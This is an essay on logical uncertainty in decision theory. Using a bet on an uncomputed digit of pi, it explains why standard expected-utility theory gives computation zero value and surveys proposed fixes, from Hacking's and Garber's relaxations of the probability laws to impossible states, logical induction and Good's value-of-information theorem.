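# The value of uncomputed information: logical uncertainty in decision theory

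## Logical omniscience and the agent that lacks it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A programmer may have a program's full source code and input and still not know what the program will print. A chess player knows all the rules but doesn't know whether White can force a win from the opening position. Both have all the information that determines the answer, but they lack the time, memory or computing power to work it out before they must act, which makes them bounded agents.

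Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It has a well-developed account of what evidence is worth, but its standard form assumes that the agent has already drawn every conclusion its beliefs support, so drawing one more is worth nothing. Yet people do pay for such things. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) mentions companies that pay to learn how to speed up a manufacturing process, and readers who buy books on speed-reading. What are such purchases worth, and can a theory of rational choice account for their value?

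### Credence, expected utility and the value of information

The theory starts from degrees of belief. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1950) introduced them by comparing his belief that it would rain the next day with his weaker belief that the roof above him would collapse. A degree of belief is now usually called a credence, and it takes a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Probabilism is the norm that rational credences obey the laws of probability. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson illustrate it with a conservationist who wonders whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. If her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.9, her credence that it will not must be 0.1.

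Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome) × u(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with equal odds of losing 10 euros and winning 20. If utility equals money, the gamble has an expected utility of 5, which falls to 0 if the chance of losing rises to two thirds. The standard advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if following this advice.

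Now suppose the agent can find something out before choosing. Call the unknown X. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning X, minus the expected utility of choosing now:

VOI(X) = Σₓ P(X = x) × maxₐ EU(a, given X = x) − maxₐ EU(a)

The first term is the agent's expected utility if it can pick a different act for each thing it might learn, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The second is its expected utility if it must pick a single act without learning anything. In Halpern and Pass's example, an investor can buy a bond, which yields 1 whatever happens, or a stock, which yields 3 in a good state of the world and −4 in a bad one. The investor's credence in the good state is 2/3, which gives the stock an expected utility of 2/3, so the investor buys the bond. An investor who could learn the state first would buy the stock in the good state and the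 bond in the bad one, for an expected utility of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3. The information is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

A textbook treatment, *The Value of Information and Control*, lists the properties that make this quantity useful. It is never negative, because at worst the agent can ignore what it learns (a result close to what philosophers call Good's theorem). It is zero if the same act is best whatever the agent learns. It is also the most the agent should pay for the information. In the textbook's example, knowing the weather raises the value of an umbrella decision from 77 to 91, so no forecast is worth more than 14.

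### A bet on a digit of pi

Suppose an agent can bet on a specified digit far out in the decimal expansion of pi. The agent wins 10 if the digit is even and loses 12 if it is odd. Refusing yields 0. The agent knows what pi is and how to compute its digits, but has not computed this one.

The natural credence in "even" is 0.5. Taking the bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so the agent should refuse and get 0. If it could learn the parity first, it would take the bet when the digit was even and refuse when it was odd. Its expected utility would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so learning the parity is worth 5.

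That figure depends on p, the agent's credence in "even". Taking the bet is worth 22p − 12, which is positive only when p exceeds 6/11, or about 0.545. Below that threshold, the agent would have refused the bet, so learning the parity is worth 10p, for the wins it would otherwise have missed. Above the threshold, the agent would have accepted, so learning the parity is worth 12(1 − p), for the losses it now avoids. The value peaks at roughly 5.45 at the threshold and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, because an agent that is already certain gains nothing from learning the answer.

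Halpern and Pass use a similar bet on whether a given number is prime, with payoffs of 1,000 for a right answer, −1,000 for a wrong one and 1 for saying "pass". They expect many people without a computer to pass on all but simple inputs. Primes are sparse among large numbers, so anyone who knows this has some reason to answer "not prime", unless the questioner chose the number to be difficult. The digit of pi is a slightly cleaner case because there is no comparable reason to favour even over odd.

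### Why the axioms leave nothing to compute

The credence of 0.5 violates the laws of probability. These laws require that credences are never negative, that every logical truth has credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B whenever A and B cannot both be true.

Suppose that A entails B. Then B can be true in two ways that exclude each other: A holds (and B with it), or B holds without A. By the addition rule,

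P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

and since the last term cannot be negative, P(A) is at most P(B). An agent can never be more confident of a claim than of something the claim entails.

Let A be the mathematical axioms and the definition of pi needed to calculate the digit. The agent is certain of these, so P(A) = 1. If the digit is even, A entails that it is even, so the agent's credence in "even" must be 1. If the digit is odd, A entails that it is odd, so the credence in "even" must be 0. The agent is therefore not permitted any credence between 0 and 1, even if it has not done the calculation.

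Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth and of everything its beliefs imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most formal models of judgement and decision making share this assumption, and in subjective probability it rules out uncertain judgements about mathematics.

For an omniscient agent, the formula gives computing the digit a value of 0. The agent already takes the bet if the digit is even and refuses it if the digit is odd, so the calculation would not change its choice. Conditioning, the standard rule for learning, gives the same result. On learning E, an agent replaces its credence in any claim B with P(B and E) / P(E), which equals its old credence in B when P(E) is already 1. An omniscient agent gives every theorem credence 1, so learning a theorem changes none of its credences and has no value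 for any decision.

The same gap appears in a case that has little to do with mathematics. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth a million dollars to whoever learns it, inside a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. Learning the first 20 digits would cut the number of combinations to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million, which makes the search feasible. Yet the standard formula gives this hint a value of 0, because knowing half the combination doesn't change the probability of any possible secret. Adding "try all the combinations" to the list of acts does not help if the model treats trying as effortless, since an agent who can try a trillion combinations without effort can get the million dollars with or without the hint. The model leaves out the work between having information and being able to use it, and a long calculation is a pure example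 of such work.

No real agent is logically omniscient. The only obstacle to knowing a given digit of pi is the computation required, since a known procedure produces any digit in finitely many steps. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites work by Kelly and Schulte, a policy of disbelieving whatever is logically inconsistent with the evidence is unworkable even for a non-omniscient agent with unlimited computing resources.

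A bounded agent who tries to follow the theory therefore gets two conflicting instructions. It should bring its credences into line with the axioms, which for this bet means computing the digit at any cost. It should also pay nothing to compute the digit, because the result has no value. The common-sense answer depends on the cost. If the calculation costs 3, the agent should do it and expect to come out 2 ahead. If it costs 8, the agent should refuse the bet without doing the calculation. The problem is to find and justify a measure of value that gives answers like these.

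The figure of 5 comes from leaving the agent's credence at 0.5 and applying the formula anyway. The figure is probably right, but an agent with that credence is incoherent by the theory's own standards, and anyone who has calculated the digit can exploit it. If the digit is odd, they can sell the agent a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if the digit is even, and the agent is certain to lose. The usual proof that free information never hurts also relies on the axioms that this agent violates. The standard theory therefore does not justify the figure of 5.

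### How it differs from ordinary ignorance and from unawareness

A coin that has already landed and lies under a cup could replace the digit of pi without changing the payoffs or the credence. Looking at the coin would be worth 5, which is uncontroversial because both heads and tails are consistent with everything the agent knows. In the case of pi, only one answer is consistent with what the agent knows, and the agent cannot tell which.

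Logical and empirical uncertainty are easy to confuse, partly because they feel alike to the person betting and partly because observation can resolve both. An agent can look up a digit of pi in a published table, much as it can lift a cup to see the coin underneath. But it could also have derived the digit from what it already knew, whereas it could not have worked out how the coin landed just by thinking.

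An agent can also fall short by never having considered a possibility, which Steele and Stefánsson call limited awareness. They count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. In one of their examples, a conservationist asks whether a moth will eat a cactus, but it does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. Another example is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when nobody choosing between building it and importing coal considered the country's contribution to climate change.

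The agent betting on pi passes this test easily, because it can name both possibilities, attach a payoff to each and choose accordingly. Unlike the conservationist, whose list is missing a possibility, the bettor has listed one that is logically impossible and can't easily tell which one it is. In practice the two conditions often occur together. For example, someone stuck on a hard calculation may also be unaware of the method that would make it easy.

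### Savage's question and the first replies

Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose 1954 axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities, raised the problem of logical omniscience against his own theory. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". (The journal misprinted the passage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it from his draft.) The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question the same year and stressed that the difficulty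 applies to logical consequence in general, not just to pi.

Savage objects that the theory demands a calculation that may not be worth the effort. The theory also gives that calculation zero value, which is the other half of the same difficulty, and subtracting a penalty for the effort of thinking would not remove it. An agent has reason to make a calculation worth 5 when the penalty is 3, but if the calculation is worth zero, any penalty is a reason never to make it.

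Good had come close to the issue in 1950. He wrote that a person could in principle build up beliefs by reasoning alone, without collecting any evidence, but that in practice this would take too much time, and people may not care what a piece of evidence would imply until they have it. He defined a body of beliefs as reasonable if reasoning from it produces no contradiction, but made this standard more forgiving to apply by proposing to assume that a body of beliefs is reasonable until shown otherwise. A credence of 0.5 that an uncomputed digit is even could then count as reasonable, at least until someone computed the digit.

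According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good later proposed, in 1983, replacing the mathematical claim with a claim about what an accomplice knows. The accomplice knows the answer but withholds enough information that one can coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows. The encyclopedia objects that this changes the subject from a necessary truth to a guess about another person. The objection seems right for the pi bet. If the agent knows which digit the accomplice has in mind, and is certain that the accomplice has it right, then under the axioms its credence about the accomplice's answer must also be 0 or 1. The device works only if the agent does not know exactly what the question is, and in the pi bet the agent does know.

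A more conservative reply keeps omniscience as the ideal and treats every failure of it as a departure from perfect rationality. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane take this line and add an index of how incoherent a set of credences is. The view has some merit, since people's mistakes in sums don't change the standards of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, such as the axioms of arithmetic, from prescriptive advice, such as how to teach arithmetic to a child. But the bettor needs advice, and "Accept if and only if the digit is even" is a flawless standard that doesn't help someone decide whether to spend an hour finding out. An index of incoherence can grade that person's credences, but it doesn't measure how much the calculation that would correct them is worth.

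The problem of logical omniscience is still open. In a doctoral dissertation, *The problem of logical omniscience*, Estrup (2025) argues that the problem is broader and deeper than philosophers have recognised. Estrup sets out a framework that models how much computation each inference requires as an agent carries out a task by its chosen strategy.

Another group of replies changes which possibilities the agent must consider. The statistician Peter Walley called an event "apparently possible" if the agent has not yet determined that it is inconsistent with its information. By that definition, "even" and "odd" are both apparently possible until the agent does the calculation, so it can at least express a credence of 0.5 in each. Halpern and Pass's "impossible" states, in which a mathematical falsehood holds, and the later theory of logical induction take quite different approaches to the laws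 such credences should obey.

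## Probabilities for mathematical facts not yet worked out

The figure of 5 for learning the parity of a digit of pi depends on the agent's credence of 0.5 that the digit is even and on the assumption that, after calculating, the agent will believe the true answer and bet accordingly. A theory that justifies the figure must therefore allow credences between 0 and 1 in claims that mathematics already settles, and ideally give some guidance on which credences are sensible. It must also connect what the agent believes now with what it will believe after the calculation.

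### Relaxing the laws until an implication is known

Ian Hacking answered Savage in a 1967 paper, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, by tying the laws of probability to what a person knows instead of to what is logically true. Under the standard laws, if A entails B, a person's credence in A can't exceed their credence in B. Hacking applies this rule only once the person knows that A entails B.

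The bettor knows that every digit is either even or odd, never both, so the credences in even and odd must add up to 1. But the bettor doesn't yet know which parity the axioms entail, so a credence of 0.5 breaks no rule. Once the bettor finishes the calculation, the credence must move to 0 or 1. Putting those two possible results into the formula gives 5, and the agent who uses the formula is now coherent by the standard that applies to it.

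Hacking also wanted to weaken the usual argument for the laws, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of fair-looking bets that guarantees a loss. The ticket on "even" was an example. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't, which makes this test of rationality far too strict. Losing money to someone who has already calculated the digit is no more irrational than losing it to someone who has looked under the cup.

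The proposal is weak because it permits almost any credence. A credence of 0.9 in "even" also breaks no rule, and it makes learning the parity worth only 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. A credence of 0.3 makes it worth 3. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, relaxing the law until someone proves the implication leaves open what the credences should be before the proof, which is the only period in which computing has any value.

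### Treating "A entails B" as a claim of its own

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed keeping the standard laws of probability but applying them to a simpler logic, called truth-functional logic. His agent is certain of everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. It treats each claim of the form "A entails B" as an additional proposition with its own credence. An extra rule gives these propositions their meaning by requiring the agent to be certain that if A is true and A entails B, then B is true.

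Garber was working on the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory doesn't explain, and when Einstein's theory did explain it, physicists counted this strongly in the theory's favour. Conditioning on the shift can't account for that, because conditioning on a fact that already has credence 1 changes nothing. On Garber's account, what physicists learned was that the theory entails the shift. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a credence of 0.2, and thinks the entailment has a probability of 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. Their credence in the entailment is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, and learning that it holds doubles their credence in the theory to 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4.

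The pi bet works in the same way. Let A be the axioms and the definition of pi, which the agent is certain of. Garber's rule then implies that the credence in "A entails even" can't exceed the credence in "even", and likewise for "odd". The agent also knows that A entails exactly one of the two, so its credences in the two entailments add up to 1, as do its credences in "even" and "odd". The credence in each entailment must therefore equal the credence in what is entailed. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in "even" also has a credence of 0.5 in "A entails even", and learning which entailment holds is worth 5 by the ordinary formula. Since the agent obeys all the laws over this larger set of propositions, the usual proof that free information never lowers expected utility applies as well.

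This is the most orthodox way to reach the figure, but it has drawbacks. Garber's rule doesn't fix how confident to be in an entailment before checking it, so the 0.5 is still a free choice. The agent must also still be omniscient about truth-functional logic, which can be very hard. Any calculation of fixed length can be written as an enormous circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the parity of the digit follows from the description of the gates by truth-functional logic alone. An agent that is certain of the description would have to be certain of the output, so the calculation would be worth 0 again. Whether computing has value shouldn't depend on whether the problem is written as arithmetic or as a circuit. Garrabrant and colleagues add that Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

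### Impossible states

Decision theorists usually represent uncertainty with a list of states, each a complete way things might be. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka defended adding "impossible possible worlds" to the list, which contain a contradiction the reasoner hasn't detected. The pi bet has two states, one in which the digit is even and one in which it is odd. One of them is impossible, but the agent doesn't know which, and assigns each a credence of 0.5. The bet pays 10 in one state and −12 in the other. Calculating the digit removes the impossible state, much as an observation would.

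For this to give the right value, each state must include both a parity for the digit and the claim that the calculation, done correctly, gives that parity. Otherwise the agent could think the digit might be odd while expecting the calculation to come out even, and the formula would assign the wrong probabilities to the two results.

States set up in this way are convenient for modelling because the value of 5 follows by simple arithmetic. Halpern and Pass use them in their model of an agent choosing between algorithms. It is difficult, though, to decide which states to admit. If every list of claims counts as a state, the agent may doubt that "A and B" implies A, and the laws no longer constrain its credences about mathematics. If only consistent lists count, the agent is omniscient again. Hintikka sensibly wanted to admit only states whose contradictions lie too deep for the reasoner to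 notice, but this requires some measure of depth and leaves open how to divide credence among the remaining states.

### Logical induction: credences as market prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed logical induction, the proposal that goes furthest towards specifying which credences are sensible. They imagine a reasoner who sets a price each day for shares in every sentence of a formal language and must buy or sell at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5.

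A separate deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, releases a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must assign probabilities to sentences well before the process proves or disproves them.

Traders bet against these prices. A trader is a strategy that takes the day and the history of prices and returns orders to buy and sell. An efficient trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process proves the sentence on day t, every share is then worth $1. The trader has risked at most t/2 dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day, so its profit grows without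 limit.

The general definition covers sentences that nobody ever proves. On any day, a plausible world is an assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. Many plausible worlds are impossible in Hintikka's sense, because they contain contradictions that only further proofs would reveal. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but can grow without limit. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the process then proves that at least one of the two is true, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither sentence is ever proved individually.

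The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit a market whose prices are the reasoner's probabilities. It is the kind of Dutch book test Hacking wanted, with the trader as a bookmaker who has limited computing power. The bookmaker may still win some money from the reasoner, but can't win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm meets the criterion. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one "trading firm", giving each a budget and a smaller weight than the one before. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without that requirement, a sentence like "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders would buy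 it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other.

### What the prices guarantee

The prices of any algorithm that meets the criterion converge over time. If a price moved up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, which the criterion rules out. In the limit, the prices satisfy the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve and of little use on its own. A reasoner could give every sentence a credence of 0 and switch to 1 whenever a proof appeared. Its limiting credences in provable claims would be perfect, but before the calculation it would give both "even" and "odd" a credence of 0, and the formula would give a value of zero for learning that the digit is even. Logical induction also provides sensible credences before proofs are found. If a slow program always prints 0, 1 or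 2, but no general proof of this exists, a logical inductor that has seen enough examples becomes confident that the next output will also be one of these, long before anyone could run the program to check. At the stakes of the pi bet, an agent with a credence of 0.99 in the winning side would expect to gain only 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 by checking.

For sentences with no pattern that an efficient method can find, the credence approaches the frequency with which such sentences are true. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows, and the credence that it is even approaches 50%. The criterion implies this 50% figure, which Hacking and Garber only allowed.

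The value of 5 also depends on how the reasoner's present credences relate to its later ones. By the theorem of "no expected net update", today's credence in a claim equals, in the limit, the reasoner's expectation of its later credence, but that isn't enough to make thinking worthwhile. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes a reasoner who expects to find out the truth and then believe the opposite. If its credence is 0.5 now, its expected later credence is also 0.5. In the pi bet, such a reasoner would refuse when the digit was even and accept when it was odd, for an expected result of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−12) = −6, which is worse than the 0 it would get by refusing the bet without thinking.

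A further theorem, on self-trust, covers this case. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that its later credence in a claim will be above some number, its present credence in the claim, given that supposition, is at least that number. A reasoner with this property expects its later confidence to track the truth, so waiting for the calculation has a value of about 5 under the formula. The theorem holds only in the limit, and only when the reasoner has slightly blurred access to its later credences, because with exact access, sentences that refer to those credences would produce contradictions.

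### Deadlines and the choice of what to compute

A bettor usually has to decide by a certain time, but the criterion guarantees nothing by any particular day. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if its prices for the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, since a trader can make only a finite profit in finitely many days. The guarantee of a 0.5 credence applies to a long sequence of digits, not to the single digit in the bet.

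No improved algorithm could remove this limitation entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays close to 1. If such a rule existed, one could test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was still too low after the stated day, repeating the check with thresholds closer and closer to 1. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable sentence. An unprovable sentence would eventually fail the check, because its limiting price is below 1. Together, the two searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

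The other gap is that the reasoner doesn't choose what to work out, because it can't influence the order in which the deductive process supplies theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. There is no obvious way to make their algorithm concentrate on the conjecture or on claims relevant to it, and they acknowledge that it does not "think about what to think about". A bettor can put a market price into the formula and get a value for learning the digit, but the algorithm can't act on that value. They suggest that a separate program might direct the computing, using a logical inductor to judge which facts are related, though they call the idea speculative. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

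These gaps limit what logical induction can contribute to a theory of the value of computing. It gives good reason to think that a credence of 0.5 is reasonable and that thinking should improve it. But we need a different kind of theory to decide whether to spend an hour working out this digit before a bet closes tonight.

### Computable credences and the laws of probability

Recent work makes it look unlikely that a better method could give a bounded agent fully coherent credences from the start if the agent's language includes arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a formal theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which seems to require arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

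Mercier and colleagues begin with a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. An agent with these probabilities would place no value on computing a digit of pi. They show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could, "has probability 1" would define truth for the sentences of arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. Mercier and colleagues then weaken the framework so that it depends on what is provable instead of what is true. Arithmetic can define the resulting probabilities, but they are still not computable.

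Logical induction computes prices each day that are not fully coherent. These prices converge to coherent ones, but the limit is not computable. Logical induction also lacks a property that Gaifman proposed, which is that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a true universal claim should approach certainty in it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approach credences that have this property, avoid unfounded certainty and are coherent even in a weak sense.

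Greater care therefore would not make a bounded agent coherent, at least if its credences cover all of arithmetic. The agent can still do well on a narrow question. For example, the bettor's credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1 and respect every entailment the bettor knows about.

Some current work on AI assumes such credences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers statements about what probability an ideal predictor would give some event. Enough computation would settle whether any such statement is true, but a predictor with limited computing power gives it a probability between 0 and 1. The paper relates this uncertainty to a bound on the predictor's error. If the error is at most 0.02, an estimate between 0.52 and 0.68 implies that the ideal probability is between 0.5 and 0.7, except in the small share of cases where the bound fails. More computation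 tightens the bound, and the value of doing so depends on the decision. Suppose an agent is offered a bet on some event at the same stakes as the pi bet, so that accepting has a positive expected payoff only if the event's probability is above 6/11. If the agent's estimate is 0.6, it can accept when the error is at most 0.02, but it has a reason to keep computing when the error could be 0.1, because the ideal probability could then be below 6/11.

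### The explosion objection

An entry on the online forum LessWrong presents an objection to any credence between 0 and 1 in an undecided mathematical claim. An agent considers a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros), and gives a credence of 0.5 to each of the claims "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". One of these claims is mathematically false, and by the principle of explosion in classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim. The false claim therefore entails that the agent will win a billion dollars. Since the agent gives that claim a credence of 0.5, it should value the bet at no less than 0.5 × $1 billion, or $500 million.

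The conclusion is absurd, and the same reasoning supports any other price, since Q also entails that the agent will lose a trillion dollars. The faulty step is from "Q entails the win" to "the win has a credence of at least 0.5". It assumes that credence in A can't exceed credence in anything A entails, a law the agent has already broken by giving a falsehood a credence of 0.5. The objection succeeds against anyone who adopts that credence and keeps the law unchanged. Someone who wants the value of 5 must say which entailments the law still covers.

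Hacking's version blocks the argument because it covers only known entailments. The agent knows that one of the two parities entails the win but not which one, so it can't identify a claim that has credence 0.5 and that it knows to entail the win. Describing the claim as "the digit has the parity that it doesn't have" doesn't help, because that is an obvious contradiction and gets credence 0. Once the agent has done the calculation, it can identify the false parity, but its credence in that parity is then 0.

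Garber's version also blocks this inference, even for an agent that knows the principle of explosion. The agent gives half its credence to the case where the digit is even and "odd" entails everything, and half to the case where the digit is odd and "even" entails everything. In both cases, the claim that entails everything is false, so Garber's rule doesn't let the agent infer the win.

Impossible states block the objection only if the modeller doesn't add everything that follows from their contents by classical logic. The "odd" state can contain an odd digit, a loss of 12 and no billion dollars, even if the digit is really even. If the modeller added all the consequences, the state would also contain the win, the loss of a trillion and the absence of both. The modeller can easily avoid this in a model with two states, but only by deciding by hand what each state contains.

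In logical induction, worlds in which the digit is odd and no billion dollars arrives remain plausible until the deductive process refutes "odd". Suppose that the price of "odd" is 0.5 and that the billion-dollar win is extremely unlikely. If the conditional "if the digit is odd, the agent wins" is read as "either the digit is not odd or the agent wins", its sensible price is just over 0.5. That price approaches 1 only when the price of "odd" approaches 0, so the two are never high enough together to support a high price for the win. As with the other guarantees, however, the criterion does not rule out foolish prices on a given day.

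### Conditionals with false mathematical antecedents

Blocking the bad inference leaves open what does follow from a mathematical falsehood. The LessWrong entry compares the digit with a coin that has landed heads. We can easily imagine the coin landing tails, but it is hard to imagine a world with different mathematics. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles.

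Mathematicians often reason about what would follow if a mathematical claim were false. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have said that some elliptic curve is not "modular". Now that the theorem has been proved, in 1994, classical logic also allows the answer that 1 = 2, but the earlier answer still seems better.

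Conditioning can't explain why, because it divides by the credence in the supposition and is undefined once that credence is 0. A logical inductor may well have reasonable conditional credences while a proof is still far off, because its prices must allow for the theorem being false. But Garrabrant and colleagues don't guarantee this, and in the limit the inductor assigns credence 0 to the theorem being false. Impossible states can represent the mathematician's answer, but only if the modeller writes it in.

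The value of a calculation depends on conditionals like these because the agent has to compare what it would gain under each candidate answer, and all but one of those answers are impossible. This causes no trouble in the pi bet because the terms of the bet fix the payoffs. Comparing gains is harder when the payoffs themselves depend on mathematics. For example, a bank that relies on a cipher might want to know what it would lose if an unproved conjecture behind the cipher were false. If the conjecture is true, the bank is asking about an impossible situation.

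The difficulty is greatest when the unknown computation is the agent's own choice. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a deterministic program that chooses among actions a, b and c by considering what would happen if it produced each one. Its code and input already determine the output, so at least two of the three suppositions are mathematically false. If the program first proved that it would output a, it could then prove any claim about what would follow from b, including that b leads to disaster. A program that relied on such proofs could reject the better action for no good reason. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued in 2015 that handling these suppositions well is central to designing reliable decision-making algorithms. Logical induction does not yet provide a way to do this.

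## Whether free thinking can be expected to hurt

In the pi bet, free thinking is worth 5 to an agent whose reasoning leads to the right answer, but an agent whose reasoning leads to the wrong answer expects to lose 6 by thinking. I. J. Good published a valid proof in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, so the second agent must violate one of the proof's premises.

### Good's proof

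Suppose the agent can learn X for free before it acts, and let a* be the act that looks best now. The agent could learn X and then do a* regardless, which has the same expected utility as doing a* straight away. But after learning that X = x, it will pick whichever act is best given x, and that act is at least as good given x as a* is. Averaging over the possible values of X gives

Σₓ P(X = x) × maxₐ EU(a, given X = x) ≥ Σₓ P(X = x) × EU(a*, given X = x) = EU(a*)

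The value of information is the difference between the two sides, so it is never negative. It is positive if some x with a probability above 0 would make another act better than a*.

The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, also draws the result as a graph. For the pi bet, such a graph would show the expected utility of the best act against the credence p in "even". The graph is flat at 0 until p reaches 6/11, then rises to 10 at p = 1. A straight line between its two ends has a height of 5 at p = 0.5, and the gap between this line and the graph is the value of learning the parity. The gap can't be negative because the graph is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it.

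Others found this before Good. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces a proof to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

The guarantee covers only what the agent should expect, and learning something true can still lead to a worse outcome. In Pettigrew's example, someone gives equal credence to sun, wind and rain. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. They would stay in, since going out has an expected utility of 7. If they learn that it isn't raining, they go out, for an expected utility of 10. But if it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in.

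A complete and correct calculation of the digit can't mislead in this way. Whichever parity is true, calculating first does at least as well as accepting or refusing outright, and the agent doesn't need any credences to see this. The theorem is needed when thinking yields only a partial answer, or one that could be wrong.

### Which premises carry over to reasoning

Good's proof assumes that learning is free and doesn't change the facts or the available acts, and that the agent then conditions on what it learned and maximises expected utility. Conditioning also guarantees that the agent's present credence equals its expected future credence.

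Even free thinking can hurt, because it may never finish. Skyrms imagines an agent that always has more free information available and can postpone its decision for any finite time. Good's theorem seems to justify each postponement, but an agent that always postpones never acts. Skyrms concludes that one must evaluate a whole policy of deliberation, including the chance that it ends in no decision. A deadline with a default act solves the problem. In the pi bet, the agent can resolve to refuse if it hasn't finished in time, which leaves it no worse off than if it hadn't deliberated, because it would have refused anyway.

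Observing something can change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Calculating a digit of pi doesn't change the digit, so the premise that finding something out doesn't change it is usually safer for reasoning than for experiments. The main exceptions arise when an agent reasons about its own choice, especially if others have predicted that choice.

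The offer of a bet can also be informative. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds for an agent that doesn't know which decision it will face, as long as it updates when it finds out. Someone who offers a bet on a remote digit of pi may already have calculated it, and an agent that ignores this possibility no longer has Good's guarantee.

### Conditioning on a theorem

Conditioning on a theorem doesn't change a logically omniscient agent's credences. Pettigrew avoids this problem by using Hacking's idea that a world remains possible for a person until they rule it out by observation or reasoning. The person then learns logical facts the same way they learn anything else, by setting their credence in the ruled-out worlds to 0 and scaling up their credences in the rest to sum to 1.

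His example is a logic student who wonders whether "if p, then if p then p" is true in every case. The truth table has two rows, one for p true and one for p false, and the student hasn't worked out either. That leaves four worlds, each with a credence of 1/4, and the formula is a logical truth in only one of them. The student's credence that it is a logical truth rises to 1/2 when they find that it is true in the first row, and to 1 when they find that it is also true in the second.

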